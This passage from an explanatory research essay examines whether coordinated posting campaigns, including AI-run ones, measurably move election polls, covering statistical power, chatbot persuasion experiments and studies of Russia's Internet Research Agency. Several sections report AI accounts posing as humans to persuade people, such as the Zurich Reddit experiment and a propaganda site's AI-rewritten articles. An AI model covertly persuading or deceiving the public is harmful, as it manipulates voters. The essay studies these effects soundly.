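| 0.3 points | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 2.8 points |
| 0.3 points | 5 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 points | 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 points | 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.1 points |

More polls shrink the first and third terms but don't reduce later drift. Even if polls measured her support exactly every week, the minimum detectable effect would still be about five times the weekly drift, or 1.5 points for a drift of 0.3. Waiting longer doesn't help much either. With one poll a week and a drift of 0.3, a 12-week post-period gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.9 points, because the extra drift cancels the benefit of the extra polls.

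Better controls can lower that floor, but only if they account for most of the variance in weekly drift. Cutting the drift from 0.5 points to 0.3 requires controls that account for 64% of its variance. Cutting it to 0.1 requires 96%, which would leave almost no room for events that affect only this candidate. The last two rows are therefore more like a theoretical limit than a practical design. Five polls a week would also mean 5,000 interviews every week, for months before anyone knew there would be a campaign to study.

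### Why real polls do worse

The table leaves out several common problems. We can easily calculate how much some of them worsen the results, using the row with a drift of 0.3 points and one poll a week as the baseline.

| Complication | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 points |
| Weighting raises each poll's standard error by 30% | 3.3 points |
| The control is one neighbouring state with equally noisy polls and a coefficient of 0.8 | 3.3 points |
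| Both of these | 3.9 points |
| The analyst dates the start two weeks late, with no other complication | 4.2 points |

The late start makes the effect hardest to detect because the model absorbs almost a third of the loss before the analyst begins to measure it. A campaign that builds up slowly is harder to detect for the same reason. All these figures are for an analyst who knows the drift, the polling error and the coefficient. An analyst who has to estimate them from 104 polls will get either wider intervals or, with a confident prior, wrong ones.

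### What a positive result means

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose the campaign really lowers support by one point for the candidate with a drift of 0.3 points and one poll a week. The analysis would detect this loss only 17% of the time. Because only estimates of at least 2.0 points are significant, every detected loss would be at least twice the true one, and the average would be about 2.5 points.

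False alarms make this worse when researchers study many campaigns. Suppose they analyse 100 like this one, of which 20 lower the target's support by a point and 80 have no effect. With a correct model, they would find about 3 of the 20 real effects and report about 4 false ones, so more than half of the positive findings would be wrong. If narrower intervals raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, they would find about 8 real effects and 16 false ones. Journals and newspapers are more likely to publish positive findings, so readers could see a series of reports of large effects even though most of the campaigns had no effect.

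### What a null result means

A null result, where the interval includes zero, does not show that the campaign had no effect. In the same example, 83% of analyses would give a null result even though the accounts had lowered the candidate's support by a point, which could be enough to lose her the election.

The interval is more informative than a verdict of "effect" or "no effect". Suppose the estimate is −0.5 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +1.5. This rules out a loss of four points, which may be useful if someone has claimed one. But under the model, there is still a probability of about 31% that the accounts lowered her support by more than a point.

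To show that a campaign had little effect, the analyst has to set a limit in advance on what counts as little, and the whole interval has to fall within it. If the limit is one point in either direction, a weekly poll with a drift of 0.3 can never meet it, because the interval is four points wide. Of the six combinations in the table of detectable effects, only five polls a week with a drift of 0.1 can meet it. The margin for that combination is ±0.8 points, so the estimate would have to be within about 0.2 points of zero.

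## How large an effect should be expected?

Weekly polls can rarely detect a shift smaller than two or three points, so it matters whether a posting campaign could plausibly cause one that large. Randomised experiments provide the best evidence because they randomly select who receives the AI's messages, so a scandal or a jump in petrol prices affects both groups alike. But most of these experiments test chatbots, which persuade people under much better conditions than a synthetic account does.

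### Conversations with chatbots

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for three experiments. Some participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, they agreed with the model's position about 9.4 points more than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

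A shift in points on an agreement scale is not the same as a shift in votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees and would give a pollster the same answer as before.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were that day. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris raised her support by 2.1 points, and one arguing for Donald Trump raised his by 1.4. Effects were larger in Canada, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, though Poilievre's gain was only 2.5 points when the chatbot was instructed to avoid facts. In Poland, people whose chatbot supported Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people whose chatbot supported his rival. That gap combines the effects of chatbots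 arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of a single conversation was smaller.

Newer models are probably more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the AI's advantage over debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points, across nearly 20,000 conversations.

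### Why a post should do less

The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows how much the setting matters. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. A chatbot, like a synthetic account, can't force anyone to have a political debate, so Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

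The lack of a conversation explains only part of the difference between a chatbot and a post. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message, and their figures imply an effect of about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) also reports significant changes in attitude among people who only read a message, in three experiments with 4,829 participants. But participants in both studies had agreed to take part and had the message in front of them, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may look at a post for two seconds. A post also has little room for the facts that made the chatbots persuasive. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, while a short post might contain one or two.

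The size of the effect also depends on who the message appears to come from. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a brief message implying that ChatGPT was biased against a participant's party made it 28% less effective at correcting beliefs. Synthetic accounts hide their use of AI, which may make them more persuasive, but readers can still dismiss an account that seems to belong to a partisan of the other side.

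Most experiments don't include opposing messages. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI substantially increased belief when it argued for the theory, but a later correction reversed the increase. A candidate who is attacked has a strong incentive to issue corrections, although they won't reach everyone who saw the attack.

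### Posts in a feed

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested something closer to a real campaign. They had ChatGPT reword posts from two such campaigns, one claiming fraud in the 2020 US election and one spreading falsehoods about Covid-19. They showed feeds of posts to 1,200 Americans. Seven of every ten posts were campaign messages repeated word for word in one group's feeds and reworded versions in another's. A control group saw neither.

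The reworded posts made people think that slightly more of the public believed the campaign's story, but did not significantly change people's own beliefs. Belief in the exact claim rose by 0.13 on a six-point scale (interval −0.02 to 0.29). Dash and colleagues emphasise that the identical copies did not significantly raise perceived agreement. However, the difference between copies and reworded posts was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording helps.

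They consider their results a likely lower bound, because real campaigns can repeat a message over weeks. But the effect could also be smaller in practice, because hardly anyone's real feed is 70% campaign posts and the participants answered questions immediately after reading.

Longer changes to real feeds do move attitudes. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users during the 2024 US election campaign. Reducing hostile partisan content in their feeds made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and increasing it made them cooler by a similar amount. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes another experiment, in which nearly 5,000 American users spent seven weeks with either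 a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right, but switching away from it had no comparable effect.

Both interventions could change what people saw every time they opened X, whereas a network of fake accounts usually adds a few posts, so its effect should be smaller. But the second experiment suggests that opinions formed over weeks of exposure may last longer than those formed in a nine-minute chat.

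Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on unsuspecting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Their 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that Reddit banned the accounts and the research paper disappeared from public view. The experiment is therefore a poor basis for any estimate of effect size, and people who ask for counterarguments are also an unusual audience.

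### What AI changed at a propaganda site

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign that switched to AI partway through. The campaign ran DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and helped spread the false story about Zelenskyy's yachts. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. From 20 September, they had an OpenAI model rewrite the articles, and sometimes published parts of the model's instructions by mistake.

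Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible whichever set the articles came from.

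AI thus let DC Weekly publish more propaganda of about the same quality. The site didn't necessarily gain 2.4 times as many readers, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time. The model was far weaker than today's, so a campaign that adopted AI now might also become more persuasive.

### From individual voters to the polls

Three numbers turn an effect on individuals into a shift in the polls:

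shift in support = share of electorate reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of voters, lowers a candidate's support among them by 2 points, and half of that effect lasts. Her overall support falls by 0.10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. In a state with 5 million voters, that is 5,000 votes, which could decide an extremely close race. Even five polls a week and near-perfect controls could reliably detect only effects more than ten times as large as this 0.1-point drop.

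These inputs are fairly generous. Two points is how far an entire conversation moved support toward Harris. One half is consistent with the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If 40% of an effect remains after a month and it fades at a steady rate, an average of 48% remains over eight weeks, assuming everyone sees the posts on the first day. If the accounts reach their 10% gradually over the eight weeks, the average drops to 31%, because many people haven't seen any posts in the early weeks.

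Reaching 10% of voters is also hard. The Iranian network that Meta removed had about 79,400 followers. Even if all of them were American voters, they would make up about 0.05% of an electorate of 150 million. Posts can, however, reach people who don't follow the account.

| Share reached | Effect on those reached | Share that lasts | Shift in the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 50% | 0.01 points |
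| 10% | 2 points | 50% | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 100% | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 2 points | 50% | 1 point |
| 10% | 20 points | 50% | 1 point |
| 40% | 5 points | 50% | 1 point |

To shift support by a full point, the campaign would have to reach every voter, or its posts would have to work about as well as Kalla's open conversation. The scenario in the last row is less extreme, but the campaign would still have to reach two fifths of the electorate with posts as persuasive as the Canadian chatbot that argued for Carney. This is most likely in a primary or local race, because the electorate is small and many voters know little about the candidates.

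### Could apparent consensus do more?

Many researchers expect small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe attention as a critical bottleneck, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Evidence from political advertising also suggests small effects. Tadepalli notes that the effects Lin and colleagues found were several times larger than those of typical political ads, which implies that a typical ad has an effect of only a fraction of a point in an American presidential race.

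Polls would miss a one-point shift in opinion. This weakens Tadepalli's other argument, that if AI were so persuasive in practice, we should see it working by now, since every election campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

Schroeder and colleagues give reasons to expect larger effects from synthetic consensus than from the messages in these experiments. They think people follow their peers more than evidence. A swarm's agents could also try out huge numbers of variations, keep the ones that work, and stay in a community for months. They present these harms as conditional, depending partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

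A single-message experiment would miss the effect of apparent consensus. But that effect still depends on how much the posts change perceived support, multiplied by how much perceived support changes people's own views. Suppose the posts make people think a view has 10 points more support than it does, and each point of perceived support raises their own support by 0.2 points. The effect on those reached is then 2 points, as in the original calculation. A 20-point effect would require something like a 40-point overestimate of support and a 0.5-point increase in people's own support for each point.

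The multiplication does leave out people who never see the posts but hear the message from someone who did. If every point of persuasion leads to another r points among other people, who then pass it on at the same rate, the total is

total shift = direct shift / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the 0.1-point shift doubles to 0.2 points. To reach 1 point, r would have to be 0.9, meaning the message hardly weakens as it spreads. That is doubtful for false claims, given what Costello and colleagues found when participants wrote mock social media posts after their conversations with the AI. The AI's case for a conspiracy theory had little effect on what they wrote, while its case against one had a large effect.

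There is little direct evidence about the effects of swarms. Dash and colleagues found a small rise in perceived agreement, which fits the theory, but the corresponding change in belief was not significant. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage for many sources over one when the amount of exposure was equal, but its subjects were AI agents, and its findings apply only to that artificial system. In *IO Factory* (2026), Olejnik, Dong, Schroeder and colleagues built a simulator for whole campaigns. It can help generate hypotheses, but only experiments on people can show how much they change their minds. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still lists testing the effects of swarms as a research priority.

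For most campaigns, the best guess therefore seems to be a shift of a few tenths of a point or less, with a small chance of a much larger one.

### Adding this knowledge to the analysis

CausalImpact makes no use of such a guess, and in effect treats a 10-point loss as no less plausible in advance than a 0.1-point loss. An analyst can add a prior for the effect afterwards. If both the prior and the BSTS estimate follow bell curves, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

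combined estimate = w × BSTS estimate + (1 − w) × expected effect

w = v² / (v² + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the BSTS estimate, and v is the standard deviation of the prior, which represents how far the true effect might plausibly be from the expected one. A model of the whole period, written in Stan for example, can put the same prior on the coefficient of a campaign indicator.

The earlier estimate of the attacks' effect on the invented candidate was −4.0 points, with an interval from −6.2 to −1.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. Suppose the analyst expected a loss of 0.1 points.

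| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the BSTS estimate | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 5% | −0.3 | −0.8 to +0.2 |
| 0.5 points | 17% | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.1 |
| 1 point | 44% | −1.8 | −3.3 to −0.4 |
| 2 points | 76% | −3.1 | −5.0 to −1.1 |
| No prior | 100% | −4.0 | −6.2 to −1.8 |

A prior standard deviation of 0.5 points is reasonable for an ordinary campaign. If a campaign reaches 2% to 30% of voters, moves their opinion by 0.2 to 4 points, and 30% to 80% of that effect lasts, the overall shift is between about 0.001 points and just under 1. With this prior, an apparently clear four-point loss becomes an uncertain loss of less than one point. The prior also corrects for the tendency of significant results from weak designs to exaggerate the true effect.

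Someone who takes the argument about swarms seriously could object that a single bell-curve prior practically rules out an exceptional campaign. The analyst can answer by mixing two priors, for instance giving a 95% chance to an ordinary campaign with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a 5% chance to an exceptional one with a standard deviation of 2. The four-point estimate then raises the probability of an exceptional campaign from 5% to about 66%.

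That result would be striking, but it assumes that no unmodelled news event affected the candidate. If such events could have moved her support in either direction with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the probability of an exceptional campaign is only about 10%. A shift of that size is within the range of plausible effects of the Comey letter. Scandals that lower a candidate's support by several points are far more familiar than posting campaigns that do, so a very large estimate should usually make the analyst look for a missed event.

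The prior has to come from evidence other than the polls under study, and the analyst should set it before seeing the estimate. Even then, the prior can't turn weak polls into proof that a campaign did nothing. With one poll a week, a weekly drift of 0.3 points and a prior standard deviation of 0.25, the combined interval is only 3% narrower than the prior's own. A confident report of "almost no effect" would then be based almost entirely on the experiments behind the prior, and readers can see this only if the analyst also publishes the estimate without the prior.

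## What have studies of real campaigns found?

No published study appears to have used BSTS to estimate how a coordinated posting campaign affected opinion polls. The closest applications measured other outcomes. Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues used CausalImpact to study activists in Brazil and measured searches and engagement. Gallacher and Heerdink (2019), in *Measuring the effect of Russian Internet Research Agency information operations*, applied what they call causal impact modelling to Reddit threads and measured how people wrote to each other.

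Researchers using other designs have come closer to measuring whether coordinated posting moves public opinion. Most of them studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg organisation whose fake American accounts posted on Twitter around the 2016 presidential election. Employees working in shifts wrote those posts, before AI could do the work, so this research is about human-run campaigns.

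### Retweets and Trump's ratings

The best-known positive result comes from *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019). Ruck's team compared weekly retweets and likes of the IRA's posts with Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's poll ratings. An extra 25,000 retweets in a week predicted a rise of about one point in Trump's rating the following week, while his rating did not predict later retweets. The team also reports that the result held after adjusting for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account, and that the IRA's success on Twitter did not predict Clinton's ratings.

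The team used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. Researchers often use it to test for Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past can achieve. With one week of history, the test compares two equations:

supportₜ = a + b × supportₜ₋₁ + errorₜ

supportₜ = a + b × supportₜ₋₁ + c × retweetsₜ₋₁ + errorₜ

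If the second equation predicts support significantly better, retweets are said to Granger-cause support. The name is misleading because the test is only about prediction. A falling barometer Granger-causes storms because it helps predict them, even though it doesn't cause them.

The test could have found the effect that Ruck's team reported, one point per 25,000 retweets, even if the retweets changed nobody's mind. For example, good news for Trump might excite his supporters, who immediately retweet IRA posts 25,000 more times. The same news might raise his published rating by one point a week later, because pollsters need several days to interview people and release the results.

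A real cause can also fail the test. If friendly accounts post most when a candidate is about to lose support, and post just enough to prevent the loss, her support stays level and their posting doesn't help predict it.

Something like the first example may have happened in 2016. The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn’t demonstrably push Trump’s poll numbers higher* (2019) points out that average retweets peaked in the week of 14 July, and the Republican convention ran from 18 to 21 July. A convention can raise a candidate's rating regardless of troll activity.

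The poll data were also poor. Ruck's team put Trump's support at about 44% that week, but his average on FiveThirtyEight, which compiled the polls, never exceeded 38.3% between 7 and 21 July. The team apparently averaged the raw polls, and the second most common poll in the data, from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times, consistently overstated Trump's support. A change in the mix of polls could therefore have produced a false rise.

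The Washington Post also objects that retweets and ratings were only weakly related, with an r-squared of 0.27. That is a correlation of about 0.52, which is common between series that drift independently. But this objection is less damaging than the one about the polls, because the figure comes from a chart of retweets against ratings, while the main result is about changes in ratings that followed changes in retweets.

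The size of the supposed effect is another reason for doubt. The IRA's most popular tweet before the election had 97,498 retweets. At Ruck's rate, these would have gained Trump almost four points if they had all come in one week. But the tweet came from an account posing as a liberal black woman and showed a video of a woman in distress, which seems unlikely to have won him votes.

Ruck's team was more cautious than some headline writers. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) quotes them as saying they were testing "prediction, not causality". They thought it unlikely that 25,000 retweets alone could influence one percent of the electorate, and they acknowledged that they had not controlled for exposure to American news media.

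That omission matters because news coverage may also predict the polls. *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis* (2019) applied a Granger test to news topics and the gap between the candidates in the polls, and concluded that coverage of Clinton's emails played a key role close to election day. If retweets and news coverage can both predict the polls, neither test can show which of them moved opinion.

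*The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) defends Ruck's study, stressing that retweets predicted Trump's ratings but the number of IRA tweets did not. This pattern makes sense if disinformation works only when real people pass it on, but excitement about Trump would also produce it. The IRA controlled only how much it tweeted. Its audience decided how much to retweet, so retweets partly measured how enthusiastic Trump's supporters were.

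### Effects on conversation

Gallacher and Heerdink asked whether the IRA made online arguments more divided. On Twitter, they studied posts about Black Lives Matter, a movement against police violence that the IRA had targeted by posing as both supporters and opponents. They recovered 9.5 million of 17.3 million tweets from January 2016 to March 2017. The rest, including the IRA's own tweets, had disappeared. This helped the study because the remaining tweets showed only how other users behaved.

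For each day, researchers used retweets to place users on a line from support to opposition, and measured polarisation by how clearly the users formed two separate camps. Days with more IRA activity preceded days with more polarisation. But the IRA probably posted more when a police shooting was in the news, and a shooting would divide people even without the IRA's posts.

The significance test was also too lenient. Gallacher and Heerdink compared IRA activity over the previous one to seven days with polarisation over the next one to 20, giving 140 combinations. They shuffled the daily polarisation scores to find out how large a correlation chance could produce. Shuffling treats the days as independent, although a heated argument usually lasts several days. If 80% of an unusual value in either series carried over to the next day, a simple correlation test that ignored this would give a false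 positive about 22% of the time instead of 5%.

Their Reddit data were better, because Reddit had left the IRA's posts online. Threads that IRA accounts started contained more toxic language and more attacks on people's identity. When the accounts joined existing threads, the quality of the next 25 to 100 posts changed measurably. Unlike a study of one election, a study of threads has many cases and an exact time for each intervention. But trolls choose which threads to join, and they may prefer those that are about to turn nasty.

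A more recent study of conversation found no significant effect. *There was coordinated inauthentic user behavior in the COVID-19 German X-discourse* (2025) examined 102,147 tweets with the hashtag #nocovid, which both supporters and opponents of strict pandemic rules used. It flagged 4,523 users who repeatedly matched other users' actions within ten minutes, then counted coordinated and other tweets in five-minute intervals. Past counts of coordinated tweets did not significantly improve predictions of the number of other tweets at delays of up to an hour (p-values of 0.59 and 0.41).

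The researchers conclude that coordination had no effect, which is too strong for a null result, especially since an hour is too short for people to change their minds and start posting differently. They also acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been genuine activism, and one of the three main groups they found consisted largely of travel and marketing bots. A null result for this mixture is weak evidence about a campaign with a single purpose. It also doesn't contradict Ruck's study, which concerned poll ratings a week later rather than how much people tweeted within the hour.

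### Holidays in Russia

Most of these studies are weakened by the fact that trolls respond to the news. For example, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) note in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* that IRA accounts reacted when Clinton stumbled while leaving a ceremony on 11 September 2016. To get around this, Almond and colleagues used changes in posting on Russian holidays, which are unrelated to American politics.

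The IRA's English-language posting fell by about 35% on Russian public holidays. If those holidays have no other influence on an American election, any change in the candidates' prospects on those days should reflect the drop in posting. This is a natural experiment, because the holidays change the amount of posting much as a researcher would by random assignment.

Because no daily polls covered the whole period, Almond and colleagues used prices on PredictIt, an American betting market. From November 2014 to November 2016, the Republicans' chance of winning was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays than on surrounding days, and the Democrats' was about 0.9 points higher. A second market, run from Iowa, showed similar changes. American holidays had no such effect. If the effect scales in proportion to the amount of trolling, removing all of it would have moved the odds by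 about three points.

In the earlier example of a tied race, a three-point change in the odds is equivalent to about 0.2 points of support. Traders are less certain early in a race, so the same change would be equivalent to more support then, but probably still less than a point.

This is the cleverest of the designs, but its result depends on only 15 holidays. The last was 12 June 2016, because Russia has no public holiday between then and 4 November, and the betting data for the November holiday were incomplete. The study therefore includes no holidays from the last months of the race, when most people were paying attention.

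With so few dates, American news can also distort the average. The Orlando nightclub shooting happened on 12 June 2016, and Republicans voted in the Nevada caucuses on 23 February and the Michigan primary on 8 March, both Russian holidays. If the news on one of the 15 days moved the odds by five points, it would move the average by 0.33 points, more than a third of the estimated effect. Repeating the analysis on thousands of random sets of 15 dates would be a useful placebo test.

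Voters also had no obvious reason to change their minds for one day. The traders may instead have responded to a slightly different mood on Twitter, in which case the posts affected predictions about the election more than they affected support. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, but their data covered only eight holidays, all at least three years before the vote.

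### People who saw the posts

Another approach is to identify people who saw a campaign's posts and check whether they changed. In *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact*, Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020) compared what people did on Twitter before and after an IRA account first contacted them. They found significant changes in how often people tweeted and in the sentiment of their tweets, according to Almond and colleagues, but did not claim that the contact caused these changes.

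Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied attitudes as well as behaviour. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter identified 4,256 Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts for them, so they could see which respondents had interacted with these accounts between the surveys. They defined interaction as liking or retweeting an IRA post, following an IRA account, or following someone who mentioned one.

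Bail et al. (2020) studied American Twitter users who interacted with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). They found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, opinions on policy and which political accounts people followed. But the main analysis compared only 44 people who had interacted with the IRA for the first time that month with 1,106 who never had. A simple calculation puts the minimum detectable effect at about 0.43 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from a few tweets. A longer analysis, from February 2016 to April 2018, had 213 people in the first group and could have detected an effect about half that size, but its only outcome was where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative.

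An effect would also have been hard to find that month. The election was over, and Twitter had suspended many of the IRA's accounts, reducing the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The main analysis left out people who had interacted with the accounts earlier, who may have been the most affected. Among users who did interact with the IRA, those interactions made up only about 0.1% of their Twitter activity.

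*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence about the 2016 US election. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and October 2016, then asked how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and checked which came from accounts that Twitter later attributed to foreign campaigns.

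In the last month of the race, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The IRA posts were very unevenly distributed. A tenth of the respondents received 98% of them, and the typical respondent received none in a given week. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats and independents.

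Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference in April with that person's vote in November. This removes the influence of fixed traits, such as having always been conservative. They estimated that the posts changed Trump's vote by −0.18 points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They also found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's opinions on issues or in how far apart they thought the candidates were.

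About a fifth of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If the respondents were typical of those users, a gain of 0.78 points among them would have raised Trump's support among all adults by 0.16 points. BSTS could not set a limit that tight from weekly polls, where its margin for the invented candidate was ±2.6 points.

The limit assumes that people who saw more IRA posts were not changing their views for other reasons. Someone who warmed to Trump over the summer might have followed more of his supporters, who retweeted the IRA. That would make the posts look effective when they were not, so it cannot easily explain a null result. A bias that hid a real effect is possible but less obvious. Eady and colleagues say they cannot treat the relationship as causal.

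A more serious limitation is that about 15 respondents, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure to the IRA's content. Many of the most exposed respondents were committed Republicans who would have voted for Trump anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that this campaign gained few votes directly on Twitter, but poor evidence about how the same posts would affect undecided voters. The researchers also had no record of which posts people looked at, so they counted every post in a person's feed as one that the person could have seen.

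### Why the results differ

Each design replaces the assumption that BSTS makes about the weeks after a campaign starts with a different one.

| Design | Comparison | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| BSTS | Actual support with a forecast from before the start | The controls capture every later influence that goes beyond ordinary drift |
| Granger test, read as causal | Weeks after heavy posting with weeks after light posting | Nothing else affects posting first and the polls later |
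| Exposure panel | Changes in people who saw many posts with changes in people who saw few | The two groups would otherwise have changed equally |
| Holidays | Days when the operators rested with ordinary days | The holidays affect the outcome only through the campaign |

BSTS would have been a poor choice for studying the IRA's effect on the race between Trump and Clinton. The IRA's English-language operation started around 2014, long before Trump was a candidate, so there was no polling on the race from a period without the operation. The other three designs don't need such a period, because they use differences in how much the accounts posted or in who saw the posts. But they can miss an effect that was the same every week and for everyone. For example, if the IRA had steadily lowered trust in elections across the whole country, BSTS with a suitable start date might have detected it, while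 an exposure panel would not.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Bail and colleagues measured attitudes a year after the election, Eady and colleagues measured votes, Almond and colleagues measured traders' expectations, and Gallacher and Heerdink measured arguments on Reddit. The IRA could, for example, have made those arguments nastier without winning Trump any votes.

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears when the results are in the same units. The betting odds suggest a total effect equivalent to a few tenths of a point of support, which is roughly compatible with Eady and colleagues' upper limit of about 0.16 points because that limit covers only people on Twitter, while the holidays probably reduced the IRA's posting on Facebook and Instagram too.

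Ruck's figure is much harder to reconcile with the others. The Washington Post cites an estimate by the security company Symantec of fewer than 120,000 tweets and retweets of IRA posts in October 2016, or about 27,000 a week. If 25,000 retweets caused a one-point rise, the operation would have added about a point to Trump's support that month, more than six times Eady and colleagues' upper limit.

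Word of mouth could close the gap only if it multiplied the direct effect more than sixfold, which would require an r of about 0.85 in the formula from the previous section. Ruck's team raises another possibility, that the tweets were part of a larger operation on several platforms and retweets might reflect the success of all of it. The simplest explanation is that excitement about Trump and the mixture of polls produced most of the relationship. The exposure panel deserves more weight because it followed individuals, measured their votes and covered the election.

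### Campaigns that use AI

None of this research measures an AI-run campaign. The German study was published in 2025 but uses tweets from March 2020 to January 2023. The closest evidence, Wack and colleagues' survey experiment with articles from DC Weekly, did not measure support for a candidate. No published study appears to have estimated whether AI agents posting on a real platform changed support for a candidate.

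The IRA results may not apply to AI-assisted campaigns. Most exposure to the IRA's posts was among people who already agreed with them, and an operator with AI could write for many other audiences with little effort. But an AI-run campaign would still have to compete for attention, and the average feed in 2016 contained about 35 times as many posts from news media and politicians as from the IRA.

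The holiday design may also stop working, because software can keep posting on holidays. Researchers could look for other interruptions, such as an outage at the company whose model writes the posts. They would need to know which model the operators used and check that the outage did not also keep ordinary users from posting or interrupt news coverage.

### Data for stronger tests

The best of these studies depended on Twitter's willingness to share data. The company published the IRA's posts and gave Bail and colleagues account identities that were not public. X, as Twitter is now called, has since restricted academic access, which prevented the German researchers from expanding their dataset.

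The most useful addition would be records of how many people in each region saw each of a campaign's posts each day. An analyst could then see when the campaign began to reach voters and which regions it missed, and choose the start date and controls without guessing. If survey respondents let researchers link their answers to their own exposure records, a panel study like Eady and colleagues' could also use the posts that respondents actually saw.

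Researchers can now request such data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to share public data with qualifying researchers who study risks to society, including risks to elections. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the Act covers risks within the EU, so it could help a study of a campaign in Hungary much more than a study of one in Texas.

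Even with complete exposure records, researchers would face the problem that people don't see posts at random. An experiment would solve this. Bail and colleagues write that the most valid design might be to send troll-style messages to real users, but that this would be highly unethical. It would be better for a platform that is still investigating a suspicious network to hide the network's posts from a randomly chosen half of the users who would otherwise see them. Nobody would see more of the campaign than they would have without the experiment.

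The platform would then ask both groups whom they support. If it had also asked them beforehand, and 3% of people changed sides in between, it would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Detecting a half-point effect would take about 19,000 in each group. Those samples are large for a survey but small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

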